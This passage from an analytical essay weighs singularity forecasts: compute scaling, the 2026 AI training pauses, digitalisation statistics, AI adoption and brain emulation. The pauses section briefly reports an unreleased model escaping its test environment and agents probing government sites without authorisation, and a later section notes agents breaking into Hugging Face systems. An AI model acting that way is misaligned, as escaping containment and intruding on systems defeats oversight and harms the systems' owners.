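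| Spending stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 7.5 months | Spring 2030 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms slow in proportion | 19 months | Autumn 2035 |

*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, expecting training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out. Another six years' worth of scaling at the pace seen since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The forecast of a long wait also assumes that training models to reason does not give them sufficiently general new abilities, and that the systems of about 2030 still fall short of the crucial thresholds. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence against the first assumption, but reasoning training works best in mathematics.

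### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow AI by choice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one kind of training stopped for two weeks, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September the company paused training again after further unauthorised behaviour by its agents (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It resumed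 on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access for the models (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

On 28 September OpenAI also shelved the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Shelving a release costs a company revenue but does not necessarily slow its research, since staff can still use the model internally.

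Anthropic's delay is different because no particular incident prompted it. On 30 November the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial concession, since American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

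These interruptions add up to about ten weeks at two companies, which hardly matters for a 20-year forecast. Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so a developer resumes with more compute and can make up some of the lost time.

Amodei's proposed legislation could have a larger effect. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle by half, but it would quadruple a cycle that AI had shortened to one month. The rule would therefore slow the self-improvement loop most when the loop was fastest, and set a legal minimum on the time each generation takes. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements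 in safety, but he does not specify the thresholds.

OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Politicians have been slower to act. Vice-President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", but TechRadar's report on the remark found hardly anyone willing to slow the race.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but considers it inadequate. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to make such an agreement more likely. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

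ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would not simply overtake the United States, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies released new models more slowly. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. This effect makes a moderate American slowdown less risky than it looks, but would not protect America's lead through the many years that Lifland has in mind.

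### Delay or prevention

A slowdown in spending could postpone a transformation by many years without preventing it. At the present rate, training compute would grow 3,125-fold in five years. If spending on training stopped growing for good and chips improved only 1.4-fold a year, the same growth would take 24 years. That is still within the 20 to 30 years the popular forecasts allow, and better algorithms would shorten the wait. If chips improved only 1.2-fold a year, it would take 44 years. A shortage of power stations or memory factories is therefore a weaker reason to doubt the forecasts than a lasting end to progress in chip technology would be.

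Restraint could prevent a transformation for 30 years only if it covered every country able to build large data centres and survived many changes of government. Enforcement would be easiest at the beginning, because large AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's public tracker covers just 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. However, if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs a gigawatt today will need about 4 megawatts in five years, and inspectors will have to find thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

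## Official statistics on digitalisation

The popular claim about total digitalisation is that nearly all payments, records, services and work will be digital by the mid-2040s. This needs far less computing power than advanced AI. Statistical offices and central banks have tracked parts of digitalisation for years, while no such statistics exist for the copying of human minds, so the claim is easier to test than most claims about the singularity.

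### People online and offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people used the internet in 2026. That is 76% of the world's population, up from 74% in 2025 (ITU, 2026). The agency counts anyone who has been online in the past three months, so the total includes people who hardly use it.

Two billion people remain offline. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The gap is smaller between towns, where 82% are online, and the countryside, where 63% are.

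Missing networks explain only a small part of why people are offline. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so those out of range make up at most an eighth of the 24% who don't use the internet. The rest could get a signal but lack a device, the money, the skills or the interest. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%. In low-income countries, 43% of people aged ten and over don't own a mobile phone.

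The share of people online won't reach 100% by 2038, as it would if it kept rising by two percentage points a year. The population includes babies, and new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

### Why the last tenth takes longest

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly because few people know or trust the technology. It speeds up as users persuade others and prices fall, then slows when the remaining people are the hardest to reach or the least interested.

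The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, in which the odds grow by the same percentage every year. The odds are the share of people who use a technology divided by the share who don't. They are 1 when half of people use it, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The odds therefore grow ninefold between 50% and 90% and elevenfold between 90% and 99%, so the 9-point rise takes longer than the 40-point rise before it.

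The European Union, for example, wants all key public services to be fully online by 2030. Capgemini's *eGovernment Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) measures progress towards this target. In November 2025, testers posing as ordinary users visited more than 14,000 government websites and tried 96 services, such as those people need when they move house or start a business. A score of 100 means people can complete every step online.

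The score for citizens' services was 74.6 in 2021 and 84.6 in 2025, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). These two values are enough to fit a logistic curve by hand:

1. The odds in 2021 were 74.6 / 25.4 = 2.94.
2. The odds in 2025 were 84.6 / 15.4 = 5.49.
3. They grew 1.87-fold in four years, or about 17% a year.
4. Five more years at that rate give odds of 12.0 in 2030, which is a score of 12.0 / 13.0, or 92.3%.

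The European Commission also forecasts 92.3 for 2030 and expects the full score only in 2058. The hand-fitted curve passes 99.9 in the same year but never reaches 100.

A straight line through the same two scores would reach 100 in 2031. The data cannot yet show whether the line or the curve is right, because the score rose by 2.3 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with 2.5 on the line and about 2.2 on the curve. But the services still missing are difficult ones. Capgemini found that health has the lowest score of any area, at 76.4. Services for people from another EU country score 75.3 because national systems often cannot exchange documents.

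The speed of adoption is also uncertain. The table shows when the score would reach each level if the odds grew faster or slower than they have so far.

| Score | Odds grow 10% a year | Odds grow 17% a year | Odds grow 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 95 | 2038 | 2033 | 2031 |
| 99 | 2055 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 99.9 | 2080 | 2058 | 2048 |

The date for reaching 90 moves by only three years, but the date for reaching 99.9 moves by 32. A large error in the assumed speed therefore has little effect on a forecast that most services will be online, but it undermines a forecast that all of them will be online by 2045. That second forecast would also be wrong if adoption levelled off at 95%, and such a ceiling is seldom visible in early data.

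The curve is only a rule of thumb, and governments can exceed it. In Cyprus, the share of people who used an electronic identity to reach online services rose from about 9% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The Commission expects its score for online access to health records to reach 100 by 2028.

All these scores measure what people could do online. In 2025, 68% of EU residents actually dealt with public authorities online. The share was 21 percentage points lower among people aged 65 to 74 than among those aged 25 to 64. Use of electronic identities ranged from 12% in Bulgaria to 99% in Denmark, with Germany at 15%.

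Worldwide figures are cruder. In the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024*, the average country scored 0.64 out of 1. Online services account for only a third of that score, and the rest reflects telecommunications and education. A score of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64% of services are online.

### Cash and digital payments

In 2026, card payments outnumbered cash payments in euro area shops for the first time, according to the European Central Bank's (ECB) *Study on the payment attitudes of consumers in the euro area (SPACE)* (2026), published on 25 November. The Straits Times' *Card payments overtake cash in eurozone shops for first time* gives the shares as 45% for cards and 44% for cash. Phone payments made up most of the rest. Cash had accounted for 52% of shop payments in 2024 and 59% in 2022 (ECB, 2024), and for 79% in 2016.

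Cash use varies widely between countries. Cash made up 18% of shop payments in the Netherlands, 36% in France, 51% in Germany and 58% in Slovenia. The result also depends on which payments a survey includes. cash.ch's *EZB* cites a study by Germany's central bank that put cash at 45% of all recorded purchases in 2025. Online shopping, where people can rarely pay in cash, may explain why this figure is lower than the ECB's.

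People increasingly use cards for small payments. The average card payment fell from €59 in 2019 to €35 in 2026, although cash still dominates payments below €20. The share of companies that accept mobile payments rose from 36% to 68% in two years, according to The Brussels Times' *Cash acceptance rebounds to 92% in euro area, as digital grows faster*.

Yet only 3% of people in the ECB survey said they never use cash. Someone who makes 49 out of 50 payments by card counts as almost wholly digital in the payment statistics, but still needs a cash machine now and then. Měšec.cz's *Platební karty v eurozóně poprvé předstihly hotovost. Podvodníci obrali 5 % lidí* reports that 62% of the 51,551 respondents consider it important to be able to pay in cash. This is a stated preference, and people may value an option they seldom use. In shops, 54% preferred to pay by card or another cashless method,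 and only 22% preferred cash.

The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2025* found that 79% of the world's adults had a bank or mobile-money account in 2024. In low- and middle-income countries, which started digitalising later, 42% of adults had paid a shop or other business digitally in the past year, up from 35% in 2021. That figure includes anyone who made even one such payment, so cash probably still accounts for most purchases in many of these countries.

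### Where the trends lead by 2045

Skills are improving more slowly than services. The share of EU residents with at least basic digital skills rose from 53.9% in 2021 to 60.4% in 2025. This level requires at least basic ability in five areas, from finding information to staying safe online, so many people who fall short can still send messages or watch videos. The European Commission forecasts 68% for 2030 and expects the EU to reach its target of 80% only in 2037.

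The table extends five series to 2045 using the same method as before, which assumes that the odds keep growing at the same rate as between the two values shown.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People online worldwide | 74% (2025) | 76% (2026) | About 96% |
| Shop payments in the euro area made without cash | 21% (2016) | 56% (2026) | 96% |
| Adults in poorer countries who pay businesses digitally | 35% (2021) | 42% (2024) | 85% |
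| Citizens' public services online in the EU | 74.6 (2021) | 84.6 (2025) | 99 |
| EU residents with basic digital skills | 53.9% (2021) | 60.4% (2025) | 85% |

The first row is the least reliable. ITU rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so the true rise could have been between one and three points, which would put the 2045 figure between 89% and 99%. The agency also revises its estimates. It raised its figure for the number of people online in 2025 from 6 billion to 6.1 billion, a correction about half as large as a year's growth. Even if 96% is right, nearly 400 million people would still be offline.

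If these trends continue, "most" looks like a safe forecast for every measure by 2045. "Nearly all" looks plausible for European public services and shop payments, but not for skills or for payments in poorer countries. Even where every service is online, someone without basic digital skills may still need another person to fill in the forms.

### Remote work and firms' use of AI

Remote work has not followed an S-shaped curve. In surveys by Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, Americans worked about 7% of their paid days at home in 2019 and more than 60% in May 2020, during the pandemic. The share then fell to about 28% in 2023 and hardly changed over the next two years.

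The nature of the work limits how many people can work remotely. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classified American occupations by their tasks and found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Better software could raise that figure a little, but roofers and nurses would need capable robots to work remotely. Remote work is also an imperfect measure of digital work, because a warehouse worker who follows instructions from a scanner all day has a thoroughly digital job but cannot do it from home.

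Businesses are adopting AI quickly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites regular US Census Bureau surveys in which the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The bureau had widened its question in late 2025, which raised the reported share without any change in what firms were doing. That change doesn't explain this rise, because both figures come from the same question.

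In the EU, the share of firms that use AI grew from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. If that trend continued, it would reach about 50% in 2030. Growth was much faster in the last year, when the share rose by 48%, and at that pace it would reach about 72%. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) reports that 46.7% of firms use cloud computing, an older technology, up from 34.0% in 2021. If that trend continued, the share would reach about 63% in 2030, and AI would overtake cloud computing only on the higher projection.

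These surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it has automated half its work with AI or only uses AI to translate a few emails. They therefore show how many firms use AI, but not how much work it does or whether it raises output.

### Why countries keep cash and offline services

Cash already accounts for only about 3% of payments in Norwegian shops, a level the euro area would reach in about 2045. Nevertheless, the Norwegian parliament strengthened the right to pay in cash. Since October 2024, shops with staff have had to accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner (roughly €1,700). The government wanted a means of payment that works during power cuts and cyberattacks, and was also concerned about people who cannot use digital services.

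In surveys by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, the share of people who had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop fell from 39% in 2010 to 8% in 2022. A law passed in 2019 requires the largest banks to provide places to withdraw and deposit cash. In 2024 the government sent every household a brochure on preparing for crisis or war, which recommends keeping enough cash for at least a week.

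Such laws matter because a cash system has high fixed costs. Suppose that cash machines, armoured vans and counting centres cost €100 million a year. If people make a billion cash payments, each one costs 10 cents. If they make 50 million, each costs €2, and banks and shops have good reason to stop handling cash. Cash use could therefore decline faster in its final stage than an S-shaped curve implies, although a small share may survive indefinitely if the law protects it.

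Other countries have gone further in law. Slovakia added a right to pay in cash to its constitution in 2023, and Hungary did the same in 2025. In the euro area, 92% of companies with a physical point of sale accept cash, slightly more than in 2024, while 88% accept cards.

Offline public services also have supporters. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. The EU's research agency Eurofound warns that services designed to be digital by default can disadvantage people with disabilities, poor internet access or complicated problems. A government can meet this objection by keeping a telephone line and a few service counters open while still handling most transactions digitally.

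Failures of digital systems have strengthened the case for alternatives. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, card terminals stopped working and many shops could accept only cash. The same month, a cyberattack forced the British retailer Marks & Spencer to stop taking online orders for more than six weeks. Estonia, one of the world's most digital states, had to suspend the digital certificates of about 760,000 identity cards in 2017 after researchers found a flaw in their chips. The suspension affected more than half the population at once, which could hardly happen with paper documents.

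None of these failures reversed digitalisation. Spaniards went back to paying by card when the power returned, and Estonia repaired its ID cards and kept its online services. Such failures mainly lead governments to keep a non-digital backup, and a country with a working one is by definition not wholly digital.

### Does adoption take decades?

The statistics so far mostly describe older technologies, and AI might spread much more slowly or quickly than they did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow. They describe four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. AI research may speed up the first stage, but the last depends on habits, training, contracts and laws, which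 change only as fast as people adapt. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, firms must also prove that a system is safe before relying on it.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and reached about half only around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building and managers who thought differently about production.

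AI has an advantage over electricity because it spreads over networks that already exist. A factory owner in 1900 needed cables, motors and often a new factory to use electricity, whereas trying a chatbot today takes only a phone, and 6.3 billion people are already online. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, equivalent to about 19% of everyone online. The internet reached its first billion users about 14 years after the first public website.

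Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that using a product occasionally is different from reorganising work around it. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People probably use it more now, as AI systems have become much more capable. But a weekly user may still ask only one question a week. ChatGPT's growth is strong evidence against the idea that people need decades to start using AI, but it is weak evidence about how soon hospitals or tax offices will redesign their work.

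The dispute therefore depends on how much reorganisation AI requires. If a company could hire an AI system as it hires a remote employee, it could leave its procedures almost unchanged, and the comparison with factories would be much weaker. AI might also do part of the reorganising itself, for example by rewriting the old software that keeps government databases separate. Today's agents still fail at most long professional tasks, so companies have to build checks and new routines around them. In that respect, AI still resembles electricity in 1900, but this may soon change.

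Even slow adoption would leave time for a great deal of change by 2045. Electricity took roughly 40 years from the first power stations to supply half of factory power, and only a small part of that rise came in the first two decades. If AI followed the same timetable from 2022, it would do a modest share of the work in 2042 and half of it around 2060.

### Digitalisation without a singularity

Cash had fallen to 8% of shop purchases in Sweden before ChatGPT existed, which shows that ordinary software can replace most cash payments. AI research can also speed up before most of the economy adopts AI. In 2026, when METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, more than three quarters of American firms still reported using no AI.

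Statistics on digital payments and online services are therefore almost no help in predicting whether AI research will accelerate itself. More capable AI would probably speed up digitalisation by making services cheaper to build and easier to use, perhaps by letting people speak to an official website instead of filling in a form. But it could also give people reasons to avoid digital services. In the ECB's survey, 5% of respondents had lost money to payment fraud in 2025, and AI makes convincing fake messages easier to produce. AI agents have also broken into computer systems at Hugging Face. If they get better at this, more governments may decide to keep cash and paper records.

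## Brain implants and attempts to copy the brain

The strongest version of total digitalisation includes human minds. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Ray Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. He expects this to happen gradually, as implants take over more of a person's thinking. He also expects computers to be able to hold a copy of a particular person's brain by about 2040. Trials of brain implants offer some evidence about the merger, while the evidence about copying brains comes mostly from studies of worms, flies and mice.

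### What implants can do in 2026

A brain–computer interface records the electrical activity of neurons (nerve cells), and software translates it into commands. Much of the early research in people used the Utah array, a small grid of 96 stiff electrodes. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the array typically picks up well under 150 separate neurons but has kept working in some people for several years.

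Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a robot to insert 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's own announcements, counts 21 paralysed participants in four countries by January 2026. They use the implant to control a computer, a phone or a robotic arm. Several have moved a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Decoding attempted speech can be faster. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak clearly, though about a quarter of the words were wrong.

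In Neuralink's first patient, some of the threads pulled out of the brain after surgery, and engineers had to adjust the software to restore performance. The company says its later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and the device has caused no serious adverse events. Even if these figures are right, a complication that affects 13% of patients would have a 5% chance of not appearing among 21 people.

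In November 2026 the American drug regulator, the FDA, allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant in patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial provides the main evidence for approval. The FDA has not approved the implant itself (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and the company has not said how many people will take part or for how long.

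Neuralink now counts more than 30 participants. On 31 December 2025, Musk promised that "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery would begin in 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Elon Musk*). Unless "more than 30" means well over 30, the company implanted fewer devices per month in 2026 than in 2025.

### What merging would require

These results matter a great deal to people who cannot move, but the implants restore abilities that healthy people already have. A merger in Kurzweil's sense would have to improve a healthy person's thinking, whereas the participants in these trials use their implants mainly to operate devices.

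An implant would probably have to read far more of the brain. Even if each of Neuralink's electrodes followed one neuron, the implant would cover only one neuron in 84 million. In animals, the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once rose roughly tenfold in 17 years, from a few hundred in 2008 to several thousand in 2025. At that pace, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would take about 50 years, and reaching all 86 billion neurons would take about 135. Nobody knows how many neurons a merger would need, and more investment could speed up progress. Researchers can already watch about a million neurons at once in mice, but the method requires genetically modified neurons and a window in the skull, so they cannot currently use it in people.

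Merging also requires sending information into the brain. Doctors can already stimulate the brain with electrodes or magnetic fields, but these methods affect large groups of neurons at once. Adding a skill or a memory would presumably require much finer control and knowledge of how the brain stores it.

More wires would also do more damage, because every thread displaces brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible way to avoid this. Neurons grown outside the body would lie on the surface of the brain and grow into it, and the device would communicate with them through light or electrodes. But a patent protects an idea without showing that it works in a person.

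Kurzweil argues that phones and pacemakers have already brought people close to their machines, and that implants are the next step. If carrying a phone counts as merging with a machine, the forecast came true long ago, but merging in that sense does not imply a billionfold increase in intelligence. Even the journalist Ashlee Vance, who has visited Neuralink dozens of times since 2018, does not claim in *The Merge* to know how fast implants or AI will progress.

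### Scan, interpret, simulate

Copying a brain into a computer would take three steps:

1. Scan the brain. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. Interpret the images. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the points where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
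3. Simulate the brain. Programmers turn the map into equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and connect the model to a real or virtual body.

Ideally, researchers would also record the brain's activity while the animal was alive, to check the model against it. The scan destroys the brain, so this method could copy a person only after death.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to produce similar behaviour. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. Kurzweil hopes to re-create his late father from 50 boxes of papers, DNA and other people's memories. By this definition, the result would also be a simulation, however convincing.

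### From a fly to a cubic millimetre of cortex

Researchers have complete wiring maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The FlyWire project's map contains more than 50 million synapses and took 33 person-years of checking.

In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues used this map to simulate almost the whole brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a typical synapse, until sugar-sensing neurons activated a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model's predictions then matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons, mostly on feeding and grooming.

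This is impressive for such a simple model, and it shows that wiring alone explains a good deal about some circuits. But the model's neurons fire only when stimulated, it leaves out most chemical signalling, and it has no body. Feeding and grooming are also largely inborn, so the test does not show that a wiring map can reproduce what a particular fly has learned. Copying a person would require reproducing what that person has learned.

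In mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibres of just over 1,700 of these neurons. A separate model of the mouse visual cortex, published by Wang and colleagues in 2025, predicts how neurons respond to new films. It was trained on recordings of brain activity in living mice rather than on a wiring map, so it is closer to the diary chatbot than to an emulation.

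A human sample of similar size came from an operation for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but the first release contained only 104 fully checked cells.

### The scale of a human brain

Following the brain's thinnest fibres requires images with a resolution of about 10 nanometres. At that resolution, images of one cubic millimetre contain 10^15 points and take up 2 petabytes at two bytes per point. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of the whole brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes.

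| Brain | Neurons | Images at 10 nanometres | Largest detailed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million terabytes | About 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 2.4 billion terabytes | About 0.00007% |

Storage may be the easiest part of this problem. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold. Storing the compressed data would then take about 600,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which is expensive but possible.

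Scanning a whole human brain is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times as large, so imaging one in the same time would require at least 120,000 microscopes. X-ray facilities can already image a cubic millimetre per minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years, but their images are too coarse to show individual synapses.

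Software would have to check nearly all of the map. Experts needed more than three and a half hours per neuron to check the human sample by hand. At that rate, the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex alone would take 28 million person-years.

Computing power is less of an obstacle if simple model neurons are good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a whole brain would fit into the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, far fewer than the largest data centres contain. Researchers have simulated networks of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but they filled in the connections statistically because nobody has mapped the real ones, so these models don't contain any person's memories.

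### What a wiring map leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring map in 1986. Forty years later, computer models of the worm can crawl and respond to some stimuli, but none reproduces its full behaviour, which includes learning from experience.

One reason is that a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another. Electron microscope images show little about the receptors at a synapse or the channels that make a neuron easy or hard to excite. They also don't show the signalling molecules that spread through the tissue and act on neurons without a direct connection. In 2023, researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the map suggested, partly because of these molecules.

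A map also shows the brain at only one moment, whereas synapses change as an animal learns. A copy without the rules for these changes might remember the past but be unable to form new lasting memories.

Recordings from living brains could supply some of what is missing, but no method has yet captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In mice, light scatters too much to show single cells deep in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules by which structure determines activity in small animals, then applying them to larger brains. Nobody knows whether the rules will carry over, or which details matter. If the missing chemistry is unimportant, copying could become much easier than it now looks.

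### Costs and dates

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, more than a quarter of annual US economic output. The true figure would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated.

On average, the cost has halved about every five years since 1986. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $10 billion in the late 2070s. To reach that price by 2045, the cost would have to halve every two years. This is possible, because AI has recently made tracing much faster. Early work on the fly brain took 11.2 hours per neuron, whereas FlyWire's checkers needed about 19 minutes. But the calculation excludes the research needed to turn the map into a working copy of the brain.

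Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive programme to emulate a mouse brain to cost between $100 million and a few billion dollars. They think success would probably trigger massive investment in a human emulation, which makes a mouse emulation a useful milestone for judging forecasts. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could change the pace considerably. They also hope to attract people to the field, so they have little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

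### If superintelligent AI did the research

Supporters of Kurzweil's forecast can reply that today's pace is irrelevant. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the argument that AI smarter than humans could do 60 years of human design work in a year or even a few days. It might design better microscopes, find patterns that people have missed in existing data, and direct robots that scan thousands of tissue samples at once. Preserved tissue does not have to be kept alive, so nothing in biology prevents the scanning from going very fast.

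The reply is weaker for experiments on living brains. Very different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so even a brilliant analyst could not always tell from recordings which settings were right. Researchers would have to stimulate or silence neurons in living animals and observe the effects. Mice take weeks to grow up, and testing whether an implant lasts ten years takes ten years. Laboratories can run many such experiments at once, but they cannot plan an experiment that depends on another's result until they have that result.

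Suppose that copying a human brain would take 60 years at the present pace, including 15 years of waiting for biological processes. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would still take 15 years. Superintelligent AI that arrived in 2030 could finish the copy by 2045, Kurzweil's date, but if it arrived in 2035 the copy would not be ready until 2050.

The forecast for 2045 therefore depends on superintelligence arriving early, which many experts doubt, and on the biological work then going quickly. For example, if there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2035 and a 25% chance that ten years would then be enough, the chance of success by this route is 10%.

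This order of events also creates a problem for Musk and Altman, who see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. If people need superintelligent machines to develop the technology for merging, they will have to control those machines for years without it.
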